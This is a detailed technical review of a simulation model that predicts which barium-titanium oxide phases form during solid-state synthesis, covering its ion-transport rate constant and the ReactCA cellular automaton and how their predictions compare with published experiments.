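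The hotter samples fit less well. After 30 minutes at 700°C, BaTiO3 crystals sat directly on the TiO2 and were aligned with it, and the boundary had the regular defects that appear where two slightly mismatched crystals join. When Lotnyk deposited a very small amount of BaO at 900°C, he found aligned crystals of Ti-rich phases and no film covering the surface between them. In *Topotaxial reaction fronts in complex Ba-Ti-Si oxide systems* (1999), Hesse, Graff and colleagues also found signs of aligned growth where BaTiO3 met Ti-rich phases.

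Aligned growth suggests that the new crystal takes some of its order from the old one, which would be harder if everything between them were disordered. This evidence isn't conclusive, because crystals can also grow in alignment from a liquid on a crystalline surface. Lotnyk took his images after the samples had cooled, and a thin disordered layer could have crystallised by then. Settling the question would require observing the interface at the reaction temperature.

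X-ray measurements during heating show that part of a closely related reaction can keep its crystalline order. *β-BaCO3 facilitates a topochemical reaction route for the high temperature synthesis* (2025) studied a version of barium titanate that also contains calcium and zirconium. Some of the BaCO3 turned into a crystalline compound containing both titanium and carbonate, while the familiar route through Ba2TiO4 occurred at the same time. The Berkeley model cannot reproduce this carbonate route because its simulations start from BaO. Lotnyk's results also cast doubt on that starting point, because the BaCO3 in his films reacted with TiO2 at 575 to 600°C, apparently without first breaking down into BaO.

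## Turning atomic motion into a reaction rate

The simulations track how every ion in a disordered layer moves over five nanoseconds, but not how fast a product would grow there. To get a growth rate, Karan and colleagues first calculate how easily each kind of ion moves through the layer. They combine this with how hard the two reacting grains push the ions across to get the flow of ions, then calculate how much new product that flow can supply.

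### The flux law

The flux of an ion is the number of ions that cross a unit area each second. The model calculates it with this equation:

J_i = −Σ_j L_ij ∇μ_j

Here i and j each stand for barium, titanium or oxygen, J_i is the flux of ion i, and Σ_j means adding the contributions of all three. The chemical potential, μ_j, is the free energy that one extra ion of kind j would add at a given point. Its gradient, ∇μ_j, is how steeply that energy changes across the layer, and it drives the ions' motion. The minus sign reflects that ions tend to move towards lower chemical potential. The transport coefficient, L_ij, measures how strongly a push on ion j moves ion i.

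For barium, the equation becomes:

J_Ba = −L_BaBa ∇μ_Ba − L_BaTi ∇μ_Ti − L_BaO ∇μ_O

The first term is ordinary diffusion, in which barium moves down its own gradient. The other two are cross terms, which exist because ions in a dense material attract, repel and block each other, so a push on titanium also moves some barium. Three kinds of ion give nine coefficients, but only six are independent because L_BaTi equals L_TiBa, and the same holds for the other pairs.

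The law goes back to Lars Onsager. The Berkeley team adapted it from *Transport phenomena in electrolyte solutions* (Fong, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2020), which developed it for liquids such as those in batteries and tested it on lithium chloride dissolved in dimethyl sulfoxide. The more common approach for concentrated liquids, the Stefan-Maxwell equations, uses coefficients that represent a kind of friction between the ions. Fong and colleagues prefer Onsager's version because its coefficients come directly from a simulation and have a clear meaning, whereas the Stefan-Maxwell diffusion coefficients can become infinite under some conditions.

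### Measuring the coefficients without a push

The simulated boxes are uniform, so nothing pushes the ions in any particular direction. The coefficients come instead from the ions' random motion, through the Green-Kubo relations. These relations, a result of statistical mechanics, give a material's response to a small push from its fluctuations when nothing pushes it.

To find L_BaTi, for example, the researchers add up the displacements of all the barium ions over a time t, as arrows, to get one total arrow R_Ba. They do the same for titanium and multiply the two totals together as a dot product, which is positive if the arrows point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. They then average this product over the run and plot it against t. The slope of the straight part gives the coefficient:

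L_ij = slope of ⟨R_i · R_j⟩ / (6 k_B T V_box)

The angle brackets mean an average, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature, and V_box is the volume of the box.

This law works when chemical potential changes gradually with distance. It is least reliable at the start of a reaction, when the product layer is only a few atoms thick and the whole difference in chemical potential between the grains falls across that short distance.

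Karan and colleagues discarded any run whose uncertainty exceeded their limits, which may also have biased the results. For cross terms, the limit was 40% of the coefficient's own value, which is hard to meet when the coefficient is close to zero. The discarded runs may therefore have been mostly those in which different ions hardly affected each other. If so, the remaining cross terms are somewhat too large.

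### Ion correlations

A standard diffusion coefficient treats each ion separately. The corresponding transport coefficient, L_ii(self), comes from squaring each ion's own displacement and then adding up the squares. It is related to the diffusion coefficient D_i by

L_ii(self) = D_i c_i / (k_B T)

where c_i is the number of ions of that kind per unit volume. The full coefficient L_ii comes from adding up the displacements first and squaring the total, so it also includes how ions of the same kind move relative to each other. The correlation factor compares the two:

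f_i = L_ii / L_ii(self) − 1

With only two barium ions, each moving one step, the squares of their separate displacements add up to 2. If both go the same way, the total displacement is 2 and its square is 4, so f is +1. If they go opposite ways, the total is zero and f is −1. Independent ions are equally likely to do either, so f averages to zero. At f = −0.5, a given push moves the ions half as effectively as it would move independent ones.

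In the Ba-rich layers at 1,500 K, Karan and colleagues find that f is negative for barium and slightly positive for titanium. Barium therefore crosses these layers more slowly than expected from its diffusion coefficient alone. In Ti-rich layers the signs are reversed, and the team describes the resulting slowdown as similar but weaker.

The researchers explain this by what surrounds each ion. They counted the bonds and neighbors within 5 ångströms, far enough to include pairs of metal ions that share an oxygen. As the proportion of barium rises, titanium ions become surrounded by oxygen ions that bridge to other titanium ions, forming titanium-oxygen clusters. Titanium is smaller than barium and is known to form networks in glasses. The clustering leaves barium with more barium neighbors, and the researchers interpret the negative factor as repulsion between these barium ions.

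According to a label on a diagram in the article, correlated motion between ions of the same kind hinders transport. This seems to contradict the formula, in which ions that move together raise L_ii and help transport. In the label, "correlated" may mean any dependence between the ions, whatever its sign. The diagram's other label, that opposite motion of the two metals helps, agrees with the flux law, because barium has to move towards the titanium side and titanium towards the barium side. The journal version corrects a sign error in the preprint's definition of the part of L_ii that comes from pairs of different ions.

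### Does the reference frame explain part of the slowdown?

Part of barium's negative factor may come from the choice of reference frame rather than from repulsion. In an electrolyte, researchers often measure the motion of ions relative to the solvent. A disordered oxide has no solvent, so Karan's team measures all displacements relative to the centre of mass of the box. In that frame, the displacements of all the ions, each weighted by its mass, must add up to zero. If barium made up almost all the mass, the barium ions as a group could hardly move, and f would be close to −1 however they interacted.

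Barium makes up about 71% of the mass of Ba2TiO4 but only 25% of BaTi5O11. Suppose that all the ions moved independently and equally fast before anyone chose a frame. Measuring from the centre of mass would then give these factors by itself:

| Layer | f for barium | f for titanium |
|---|---|---|
| Ba2TiO4 | −0.87 | +0.03 |
| BaTi5O11 | −0.39 | −0.32 |

Both trends go in the same direction as those the team reports. The match is incomplete, since barium's factor in Ti-rich layers is positive in the study and negative here, and real ions don't all move equally fast. But a negative f for barium in a Ba-rich layer is not by itself good evidence of repulsion or clusters. Repeating the analysis in another reference frame, such as one that moves with the oxygen, would help separate the two explanations.

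The constraint on the centre of mass also lets the researchers leave the oxygen flux out of their rate, because the barium and titanium fluxes determine it. The preprint's supplement writes the constraint as Σ_i L_ij = 0. In the derivation by Fong and colleagues, the mass fluxes add up to zero, so each coefficient should be multiplied by the mass of ion i before summing. This error doesn't affect coefficients measured directly from the simulations, and the oxygen flux still depends on the other two.

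### The push between two precursors

The other factor in the flux law is the gradient in chemical potential. In *Modernist Materials Synthesis*, Neilson, McDermott and Persson (2023) describe how the chemical potentials on the two sides of an interface tend to even out at a rate proportional to the gradient. The Berkeley team estimates the gradient from a chemical potential diagram, which has one axis for each element. Each phase occupies the region where it is stable, and two phases can coexist in equilibrium only if their regions touch.

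BaO and TiO2 lie apart on the diagram. Karan's team takes the shortest distance between them as the difference in chemical potential, Δμ, and divides it by the thickness of the product layer, h:

∇μ_j ≈ Δμ_j / h

BaO and Ba2TiO4 share an edge, so the distance between them is zero and no ions flow. This is correct for two phases in equilibrium, and the researchers chose the shortest distance partly because it guarantees this result.

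Some evidence from another system suggests that such distances affect what forms. Neilson and colleagues discuss reactions of yttrium chloride and manganese oxide with different carbonates in oxygen. Below 850°C, lithium carbonate led to YMnO3 and sodium carbonate to Y2Mn2O7, under otherwise identical conditions. The lithium mixture passes through LiMnO2, which borders YMnO3 on the diagram but not Y2Mn2O7. To reach Y2Mn2O7 without breaking local equilibrium, the mixture would first have to form a series of other lithium-manganese oxides. This explanation came after the experiments, so it supports the idea less strongly than a prediction would have.

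*Selectivity in yttrium manganese oxide synthesis via local chemical potentials* (2021) recommends short distances on the same diagram between each reactant and the product, to avoid unwanted phases. In the Berkeley model, a long distance between the reactants gives a faster flow. Both can be right, because a large difference in chemical potential speeds up diffusion but also allows other phases to form if they are stable at values in between.

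Oddly, the distance in the Berkeley version depends only on the two reacting phases, so wherever BaO touches TiO2 the push is the same for all nine products. *Selectivity in yttrium manganese oxide synthesis via local chemical potentials* explains that in a reaction limited by diffusion, the chemical potentials should match across each face of the product layer. The difference between the two faces should then depend on the product. The model includes each product's energy separately, when it scores the reactions.

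### From a flux to K_D

To turn the fluxes into growth, the researchers need the volume of product that each arriving ion makes possible. If V is the volume of one mole of atoms in the product, n_i the fraction of those atoms that are of kind i, and N_A Avogadro's number (the number of atoms in a mole), one ion of kind i allows a volume V/(n_i N_A) to form. The layer thickens at this rate:

dh/dt = Σ_i |J_i| V / (n_i N_A)

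The sum covers barium and titanium, and the bars mean that only the size of each flux counts, not its direction. Putting in the flux law and Δμ_j/h for the gradient gives

dh/dt = K_D / h

K_D = Σ_i |Σ_j L_ij Δμ_j| V / (n_i N_A)

K_D is the effective diffusion rate constant. It summarises the ions' movement in one number for each product, contact and temperature, expressed in square centimetres per second.

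The formula becomes easier to read without the cross terms. The concentration c_i is n_i N_A / V, so most of the symbols cancel:

K_D ≈ Σ_i D_i (1 + f_i) |Δμ_i| / (k_B T)

Each metal contributes its diffusion coefficient, corrected for correlations, multiplied by the ratio of the driving force on it to thermal energy. The amount of barium in the phase cancels out. At a contact between BaO and TiO2, the driving force is also the same for every product, so the differences among the nine phases at a given temperature come from how their ions move.

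The formula that Karan and colleagues print is slightly different from the one their derivation implies:

K_D = Σ_i Σ_j |L_ij V Δμ_j| / (n_i N_A)

The printed formula takes the absolute value of each term before adding them, so opposing terms don't cancel. Suppose barium's own gradient contributes 10 units to its flux and titanium's gradient contributes −4. The flux law gives 6, but the printed formula gives 14, which is more than the 10 it would give without the cross term. So under this formula, a link between barium and titanium can only speed up growth.

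How much this matters depends on the signs of the terms. If the two metals tend to move in opposite directions, their terms have the same sign and add up correctly. The formula also still accounts for the slowdown of barium in Ba-rich layers, because L_BaBa includes it. But the printed formula could not represent a case where the two metals slow each other down, and any noise in a weak cross term would always increase K_D. This could be only a notation mistake. The team has released py-OATS, its code for the transport coefficients, so others should be able to calculate K_D both ways and see whether the order of the phases changes.

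### Results for the nine phases

Karan and colleagues calculated K_D for all nine products, as they would form between BaO and TiO2, at 1,000, 1,250, 1,500 and 1,750 K. The values range from roughly 10^-7 to 10^-4 cm²/s. Water molecules diffuse at about 2 × 10^-5 cm²/s at room temperature, which is within this range, so "liquid-like" is a fair description of the simulated layers.

Above 1,000 K, K_D is more than ten times as high in the Ti-rich phases as in the two Ba-rich ones, Ba2TiO4 and Ba3TiO5. K_D is highest at intermediate ratios of barium to titanium. The uncertainties in the coefficients are much smaller than the difference between the two groups.

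K_D is more sensitive to temperature in the Ti-rich phases, where it rises about tenfold with every 250 K and then levels off, reaching a similar value for most of them at 1,750 K. In the Ba-rich phases, it rises only tenfold between 1,000 and 1,750 K. If ions cross a fixed energy barrier, the Ti-rich rise between 1,000 and 1,250 K implies a barrier of about 1 electronvolt, and the Ba-rich rise implies a little under half an electronvolt. The Ba-rich phases are slower despite their lower apparent barrier, so something other than the barrier must be slowing the ions.

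These trends also make the gap between the groups depend on temperature, and it appears to be only about a third as large at 1,000 K as at 1,250 K. Ba2TiO4 should therefore be least disadvantaged in a relatively cool furnace, where chemists find the most of it. At the highest temperatures, the levelling off means that ion speed no longer separates most of the Ti-rich phases, so their energies matter more again.

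The lack of 750 K data isn't a serious problem for recipes in which little reacts until BaCO3 breaks down. For reactions that start at lower temperatures, the researchers would need to run longer simulations, use larger simulation boxes, or extrapolate. Extrapolating would be risky because the two groups show different trends.

### How long a grain would take to react

A layer that grows at K_D/h slows down as it thickens, because the same difference in chemical potential is spread over a longer distance. Solving the equation for a layer that starts with no thickness gives

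h = √(2K_D t)

Doubling the thickness takes four times as long. To apply this to a powder, the researchers picture each grain as a sphere of radius r0 with product growing inwards from its surface. When the layer is h thick, the unreacted core has a radius of r0 − h. If y is the fraction of the grain that has reacted, then

1 − (1 − y)^(1/3) = √(2K_D t) / r0

This equation closely resembles the Jander equation, one of the rate equations that chemists fit to experiments, except that K_D comes from simulations of atoms. Both equations treat the layer as flat, which becomes a poor approximation as the core shrinks.

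Take K_D = 10^-5 cm²/s and the team's standard radius of 0.1 micrometres, or 10^-5 cm. The reaction is complete when y = 1, so

t = r0² / (2K_D) = 10^-10 / (2 × 10^-5) = 5 × 10^-6 seconds

The whole grain would react in five microseconds, and half of it in about 0.2 microseconds. In a real furnace, the reaction takes hours. McDermott and colleagues' trial of BaCO3 and TiO2 lasted one hour, about 700 million times the predicted five microseconds, and the reaction was still largely incomplete. Larger grains don't explain the difference, because even with a radius of 10 micrometres and K_D at the bottom of the calculated range, the formula gives five seconds.

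The most likely reason is that the model treats the whole product layer as liquid-like, when most of a real one is crystalline. The formula also assumes that every grain touches its partner perfectly over its entire surface. Kamm, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of contact in *Relative Kinetics of Solid-State Reactions* by changing how grains of sodium iron oxide (NaFeO2) and lithium bromide packed together and touched. They identified several kinetic regimes, which they attribute to different limits on transport. K_D describes only how ions move through the layer.

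So K_D can't be used to work out how long to run a furnace. The simulation of the batch depends on how K_D differs between phases, while the scaling factor, s, sets the overall pace.

### Ions that change their charge

Ions carry charge, so an electric field in the layer also pushes them. If barium ions crossed faster than other ions could balance their charge, charge would build up and pull them back. The complete driving force, the electrochemical potential, includes this effect. Karan and colleagues also replace it in the flux law with the ordinary chemical potential, as a first approximation.

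They consider this acceptable for the barium-titanium oxides because barium stays at 2+, titanium at 4+ and oxygen at 2− in all the phases. They warn that it fails when an element can take several charges or when a lot of charge passes between ions, as happens in many reactions of transition metals. Titanium is a transition metal, but its charge doesn't change across the nine products.

Manganese is 3+ in YMnO3 and 4+ in Y2Mn2O7, so K_D in its present form could not reliably compare the two products chemists get by switching from lithium carbonate to sodium carbonate.

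## Simulating a whole batch of powder

K_D describes a single contact between two grains. A batch contains very many grains, and every reaction changes what the neighboring grains can react with next. The Berkeley model tracks these changes with ReactCA, which Gallant and colleagues posted as a preprint in July 2024. *Chemistry of Materials* published it in 2025 under the title *A Cellular Automaton Simulation for Predicting Phase Evolution in Solid-State Reactions*. That version included no information about ion speeds. The 2026 model uses the same grid and mainly changes the reaction score, which sets how likely a reaction is.

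### The rules of the grid

ReactCA is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change in steps. How a cell changes depends only on itself and its neighbors. This suits powders, where position matters. Each cell holds one phase, and Karan and colleagues treat each cell as one grain.

The grid is three-dimensional. In two of the 2024 tests, it was 15 cells long on each side, for a total of 3,375 cells. Opposite faces join up, so a cell at the edge still has neighbors on every side. The program starts by filling the cells at random with the precursors, in the recipe's ratio, and assigns each cell a volume of 1. The volume has no unit and is used only for bookkeeping.

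One step of the simulation goes like this:

1. The program picks a cell at random.
2. If the phase in that cell has melted, the cell will probably swap places with a random neighbor. This imitates a liquid spreading between the grains.
3. If the phase is solid, the program looks up every reaction it could have with each neighbor or with the surrounding gas.
4. It draws one of those reactions at random, weighted by score. A reaction that scores 0.6 comes up three times as often as one that scores 0.2.
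5. It decides at random whether each of the two reacting cells changes, and into which product, using the proportions in the chemical equation.
6. It adjusts the volume of any cell that changed.

Because the melting points are only estimates, the probability of swapping rises gradually with temperature. Swapping starts at 80% of the estimated melting point (in kelvin), and its probability reaches 95% at the melting point and 99% at 120% of it.

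Gallant and colleagues illustrate steps 5 and 6 with the reaction A + 2B → 3C + 4D, where the amounts are in units of volume. The reaction uses twice as much B as A, so the cell containing A changes with probability 1/3 and the cell containing B with probability 2/3. The program makes the two draws separately, so both cells, only one, or neither may change. A cell that changes becomes C with probability 3/7 or D with probability 4/7. Three volumes of reactants make seven volumes of products, so the program also multiplies that cell's volume by 7/3.

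A single step can therefore break the conservation of mass. A cell of A might turn into C while the neighboring cell of B stays unchanged, even if C contains atoms that could only have come from B. These errors average out over many steps, but the balance should be only approximate once some cells have grown or shrunk, because the probabilities in the published rule don't depend on the cells' current volumes.

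The 2024 simulations typically took hundreds of thousands of steps, and those of 2026 took millions. Because the results depend so much on chance, the researchers run several simulations from different random arrangements and average the results. To check how much runs differ, Gallant's team repeated a simulation ten times at each of several grid sizes. For grids with sides longer than 15 cells, the standard deviation of each phase's final share of the mass was below 1%.

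A solid cell moves only when a melted neighbor swaps places with it, so a cell of BaO surrounded by solid BaTiO3 can't reach any TiO2 directly. Its barium can still get there through a chain of reactions. The BaO reacts with BaTiO3 to form Ba2TiO4, which may then react with TiO2 on its other side. The grid therefore contains a crude version of a product layer between the precursors. It lacks the layer inside each grain, whose growth slows as it thickens, because a cell changes all at once and the rule doesn't depend on layer thickness.

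### The original score

In the 2024 version, the score depends on the temperature and on the energy the reaction releases:

S = ½ ln[1 + exp(14(T/Tm − 0.8))] × [1 + erf(−35(ΔG + 0.03))]

T is the furnace temperature and Tm is the melting point of whichever reactant melts first, both in kelvin. ΔG is the change in free energy in electronvolts per atom, which is negative when a reaction releases energy. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.

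The first factor is a smooth version of Tammann's rule, with no sharp threshold. For a reaction with a strong driving force, the whole score is about 0.015 at half the melting temperature, 0.14 at two thirds (the Tammann temperature), 0.69 at four fifths and 2.9 at the melting point. The score rises about twentyfold between the Tammann temperature and the melting point.

The second factor works almost like a switch:

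| Energy released (eV per atom) | Second factor |
|---|---|
| −0.03 (absorbs energy) | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 1.86 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 |

Gallant and colleagues chose smooth curves so that a small error in an energy or a melting point wouldn't turn a reaction fully on or off. They picked the four constants by hand to place the two transitions where they wanted, and found that nearby values barely changed the results.

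The weakness is at the bottom of the table, where reactions that release different amounts of energy can get the same score. Suppose two reactions share the same lowest-melting reactant, the furnace is at T/Tm = 0.8, and one reaction releases 0.20 eV per atom and the other 0.25. For both reactions, the first factor is ½ ln 2, or 0.35, and the second is 2.00. Each reaction therefore scores 0.69, and the program picks them equally often.

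This is close to what happens where BaO touches TiO2. Forming Ba2TiO4 releases about 0.30 eV per atom and forming BaTiO3 about 0.24, so their scores tie. The score does separate the weaker reactions that come later. With the energies at 600°C, the second factor is 1.23 for turning Ba2TiO4 and TiO2 into BaTiO3, and 0.15 for combining Ba2TiO4 with BaTi2O5. ReactCA can therefore use energies to determine which reactions can run and which of the weak ones will run more slowly, but not to rank the strong ones.

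The published rule also doesn't explain how the program decides whether any reaction happens at all, since the weighted draw only settles which one does. Low scores can hold back reactions in a cold mixture only if the program sometimes leaves the cells unchanged because the scores are low.

### The 2024 tests

Gallant's team simulated five recipes for which earlier experiments had provided detailed measurements. Three were recipes for BaTiO3 from the experiments of McDermott and colleagues:

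| Precursors | Simulated by-products | Observed by-products |
|---|---|---|
| BaCO3 + TiO2 | Ba2TiO4 (the most common), BaTi2O5, BaTi4O9 | BaTi2O5 |
| Ba2TiO4 + TiO2 | BaTi2O5 | BaTi4O9 |
| BaCl2 + Na2TiO3 | NaCl only | NaCl, trace of BaTi2O5 |

The simulations ranked the recipes correctly by purity. They also gave the right temperature, about 1,100 K, for both BaTiO3 and BaTi2O5 to appear in the conventional recipe. But they got the impurities wrong in all three cases, and two of the impurities simulated for the conventional recipe didn't appear in the experiment. The researchers attribute this to a group of phases with similar energies and melting points, combined with the way the program samples reactions, which gives every phase that ties on score a share of the batch.

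The fourth recipe makes CaZrN2, a nitride that Rom and colleagues first made from Ca3N2 and ZrCl4. In the experiment, ZrCl4 first turned into ZrCl3, and then a little Zr6NCl15 and a lot of Ca2NCl formed. Given only the precursors, the heating schedule and a list of possible phases, the simulation reproduced all three compounds. It also correctly ended with CaZrN2 and CaCl2 as the main products, although some Ca2NCl was left over.

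It also produced two phases that the experiment didn't show, ZrNCl and ZrN. Three reactions made most of the ZrNCl. They release 0.56, 0.64 and 0.79 eV per atom, and all three score 0.165. The reaction that Rom and colleagues think really took place releases only 0.19 eV per atom but has the same score, so the difference in driving force, up to fourfold, had no effect on the odds.

The most frequent of the three reactions needs Ca2NCl and ZrCl4 at the same time. In the furnace, ZrCl4 had already sublimed (turned from solid straight into gas) by the time Ca2NCl appeared at about 600 K. ReactCA doesn't include sublimation, so the ZrCl4 stayed in its cells and kept reacting. This explanation is supported by another experiment, in which Rom and colleagues started with Ca2NCl and ZrCl4 powders and ZrNCl did form.

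The ZrN result has a different cause. Rom and colleagues describe CaZrN2 as forming from a ZrN-like crystal whose composition varies continuously as it takes up calcium. The Materials Project data contain no such phase, and pure ZrN was the nearest match available.

The last recipe makes YMnO3 from lithium carbonate, yttrium chloride and manganese oxide. Every intermediate that Todd and colleagues had identified by X-ray appeared in the simulation, mostly in the right order and in reasonable amounts. The exception was Y3O4Cl, which appeared only in traces, possibly because the real phase is disordered and the calculation leaves out the stability that disorder gives it.

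The simulation also helped explain how the product forms. Reactions that consume LiMnO2 produced much of the early YMnO3, although LiMnO2 never made up more than 3% of the mass because it disappeared almost as fast as it formed. At higher temperatures, YMnO3 formed mainly through reactions between Y2O3 and manganese oxides. Todd and colleagues had proposed the same two routes. A reaction network can also find such routes, but its user must specify the product first.

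Two phases that Todd and colleagues hadn't seen, YMn2O5 and Mn8Cl3O10, each exceeded 10% of the mass. Todd's group later reported YMn2O5 as a common impurity with this method, so that may have been a fair prediction. Gallant's team suspects that Mn8Cl3O10 stands in for some disordered material, much as ZrN did.

The researchers also helped the simulations by adjusting their inputs. They heated the YMnO3 mixture to 1,300 K, although the experiment had reached only 1,100 K, to allow for errors in the melting points and energies. They removed compounds that the Materials Project lists as theoretical, except those that had appeared in the experiment. They excluded six others, such as ZrCl2, because chemists had made them only by other methods. They calculated the energy of Y3O4Cl themselves, because they knew the compound formed but it was missing from the database. These choices are sensible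 for testing whether the rules work, but someone simulating a new material wouldn't know which theoretical compounds to keep.

### From the barium error to ion transport

In all three BaTiO3 recipes, the simulation favoured phases with more barium than those that formed in the experiment. It gave mostly Ba2TiO4 where the experiment gave BaTi2O5, and BaTi2O5 where the experiment gave BaTi4O9. In the third recipe, it gave only BaTiO3, while the experiment also gave a trace of BaTi2O5.

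Random errors would probably not all be in the same direction, although three cases is a small sample. Differences in energy couldn't easily explain the pattern either, since the phases are so similar in energy. Gallant and colleagues suggested that the pattern came from how fast ions cross the interface, and called for a score that included this speed.

K_D, which the old model left out, is much higher in the Ti-rich phases than in Ba2TiO4, so including it should reduce the excess of barium. Karan's team calculated K_D from simulated atoms and didn't adjust it to fit the powder experiments. But the team already knew which way the old model was wrong when it chose what to add, and it tested the new model on the same family of oxides. Success there is weaker evidence than success on a system where nobody had seen the error beforehand.

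### The new score

The 2026 score keeps the temperature factor and adds K_D to the other one. With the 2024 constants put in where they have a clear counterpart, it becomes

S = ⅓ ln[1 + exp(ax)] × ½ ln[1 + exp(14 T/Tm − 11.2)]

x = K_D ΔG* / (r0² s k_B T)

ΔG* = 1 + erf(−35(ΔG + 0.03))

ΔG* is the earlier switch, a number between 0 and 2 that has no units, although its symbol suggests an energy. Here r0 is the radius of the grains, and s is the scaling factor that all reactions share.

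When ax is large, the new factor, ⅓ ln[1 + exp(ax)], is almost exactly ax/3, so a tenfold increase in K_D raises the score tenfold. When ax is close to zero, exp(ax) is close to 1 whatever K_D is, so the factor stays at about ⅓ ln 2, or 0.23.

Take two competing reactions that are identical except that K_D is ten times as high for one of them:

| ax, slow reaction | ax, fast reaction | Factor, slow | Factor, fast | How often the fast one wins |
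|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.33 | 33.3 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 50% |

The size of ax therefore determines how much the atomic simulations affect the batch. Ion speed dominates the outcome in the top row, but in the bottom row the program effectively picks at random with even odds, so the five-nanosecond simulations have no effect.

### Which part of the curve the model uses

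The printed formula doesn't settle this, for two reasons. Karan and colleagues say they use the same constants a to e as in the 2024 version, but that version has only four, none of which corresponds to the new a. They also don't give the unit for k_B T. Because ΔG* is a plain number, dividing it by k_B T doesn't cancel the unit of energy, so the right value of s depends on the program's energy unit. Switching from electronvolts to joules changes x by a factor of about 6 × 10^18.

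The January 2025 preprint by Karan and colleagues gives s = 10^3, but the journal article gives 5 × 10^13, 50 billion times as large. The only reason given for the choice in both versions is that it keeps the simulation stable and makes the reactions start at the right temperature. The preprint's formula for K_D also lacks the Avogadro number that appears in the journal version, but that is a factor of 6 × 10^23, so it doesn't account for the difference in s.

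Suppose that a is 14, the temperature is 1,250 K and K_D is 10^-5 cm²/s, with the standard radius of 10^-5 cm and a strong driving force. Then K_D/r0² is 10^5 per second, and the result depends on s and the unit:

| Value of s | Unit of k_B T | ax | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 (preprint) | electronvolts | 3 × 10^4 | Straight |
| 5 × 10^13 (journal) | electronvolts | 5 × 10^-7 | Flat |
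| 5 × 10^13 (journal) | joules | 3 × 10^12 | Straight |

With the journal's value and electronvolts, which the team uses for its other energies, K_D would do nothing.

The results make this very unlikely. The driving force enters the new score only through ΔG*, inside the same exponential as K_D, so on the flat part of the curve neither would affect the score. A reaction that absorbs energy would then score as well as one that releases it, and BaTiO3 would turn back into other phases about as readily as it formed. Such a simulation would be unlikely to end with almost pure BaTiO3, as the published one does. When the team repeated the simulations without the correlations between ions, which changes only K_D, the amounts of some phases changed. Almost certainly, then, the program works on the straight part of the curve or near the bend, and the printed s belongs with units that the article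 doesn't state. The team's ReactCA code, rxn-ca, is public, so others can check its units.

If the straight part applies, K_D favours BaTiO3 over Ba2TiO4 where BaO touches TiO2, because the switch is fully on for both and ions move faster through BaTiO3. The greater driving force of Ba2TiO4 still has no effect at that contact. Ba2TiO4 can also form where BaO touches BaTiO3, and much of it may arise this way in the simulation.

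The effect of temperature also changes. Since x contains 1/T, the new factor can fall slightly once K_D levels off at high temperatures. Karan and colleagues argue that reaction energies then become the deciding factor again. In the score, this can only happen through weakly driven reactions, which release less than about 0.08 eV per atom, because the switch has the same effect on all stronger ones. Many of the late steps between barium-titanium oxides are weak enough to qualify.

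### What the researchers set by hand

Karan and colleagues chose s partly so that BaO and TiO2 would start to react only above about 1,100 K, where BaCO3 breaks down. The simulations contain no carbonate, so without this adjustment the powders might react at temperatures where a real batch would still contain BaCO3. Because the researchers built the starting temperature into the model, it does not count as a successful prediction.

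The effect of s on the choice of products is smaller. On the straight part of the curve, changing s multiplies the scores of all strongly driven reactions by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. For example, no value of s could favour BaTi2O5 over BaTi4O9. Near the bend, the odds do change, because a larger s reduces the differences between fast and slow phases.

Every grain in the model has a radius of 0.1 micrometres, whatever powders the original chemists used. The radius appears in the score only as r0² s, so making the grains ten times as large has the same effect as making s a hundred times as large. The radius and s therefore act as one adjustable number, and the model can't test how grinding the powder more finely would change the products. It also can't represent coarse BaO mixed with fine TiO2.

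Time is missing for a more basic reason. The user sets the length of each heating stage as a number of steps, where one step is the program visiting one cell, and the rules don't define how many seconds a step represents. K_D has real units, but without s it would make a whole grain react within microseconds. Including s corrects this but also removes the real timescale, so the horizontal axis of the published curves is in arbitrary units.

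The lack of a timescale also makes the model harder to prove wrong. If an experiment ends with an intermediate that the simulation later consumes, the researchers can suggest that the experiment corresponds to an earlier point on the curve, as they do in one comparison.

Karan and colleagues call their results "ab initio predictions", meaning predictions from first principles. The term fits the DFT energies well and K_D fairly well, since the learned potential approximates DFT. It doesn't fit the score, which relies on a rule of thumb from experiments, estimated melting points, and curves whose shape the researchers chose because they behaved sensibly. The temperature at which BaCO3 breaks down is also a measured value specific to this recipe.

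However, none of these choices is specific to a single product. The temperature curve and the energy switch date from before the team had K_D, and s is the same for all reactions. So if the simulation gets the order of nine competing phases right, that isn't the result of tuning each phase to fit.

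## How the predictions compared with barium titanate experiments

Karan and colleagues tested the model on four mixtures of BaO and TiO2, comparing each simulation with other chemists' published experiments. The comparisons draw on eight papers, ranging from a 1975 paper to the 2023 study by McDermott and colleagues. Karan's team also ran each simulation without K_D in the score, so that only reaction energies and Tammann's rule determined which reactions were likely.

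All four ratios match the composition of a known compound: BaTiO3 (1:1), BaTi2O5 (1:2), Ba2Ti9O20 (2:9) and BaTi5O11 (1:5). This makes the main product fairly easy to predict, and the energy-only version often predicts it correctly too. Predicting the intermediates and impurities is a harder test.

Percentages in this section are mole percent, so one formula unit of TiO2 counts as much as one of the far larger Ba2Ti9O20. Temperatures are mostly in kelvin (Celsius plus 273).

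| BaO : TiO2 | Heating | Simulated sequence | Published experiments | Energy-only simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | To 1,500 K, then a brief hold | Ba2TiO4 and BaTiO3; then BaTi2O5 as main impurity; finally BaTiO3 with under 5% BaTi2O5 | Ba2TiO4 at 1,000–1,050 K; BaTi2O5 above 1,200 K; almost pure BaTiO3 after more than 100 minutes at 1,300 K | About 70% BaTiO3, 20% BaTi2O5, 15% Ba2TiO4 |
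| 1:5 | Experiments at 1,250–1,500 K | BaTiO3 and BaTi2O5; then BaTi4O9, BaTi5O11 and Ba2Ti9O20; finally the last two with TiO2 | BaTi5O11, BaTi4O9 and TiO2 | No amounts stated |
| 2:9 | About 1,400 K for 3 hours, then about 1,700 K for 6 hours | A little BaTiO3 and BaTi2O5; then BaTi5O11, BaTi4O9 and Ba2Ti9O20; the last keeps growing | Ba2Ti9O20 with BaTi4O9 and, in one of two accounts, BaTi5O11 | No amounts stated |
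| 1:2 | About 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 K | Mostly BaTiO3; then mostly BaTi2O5; finally BaTi2O5 with traces of BaTiO3 and Ba6Ti17O40 | The same order and the same impurities | No amounts stated |

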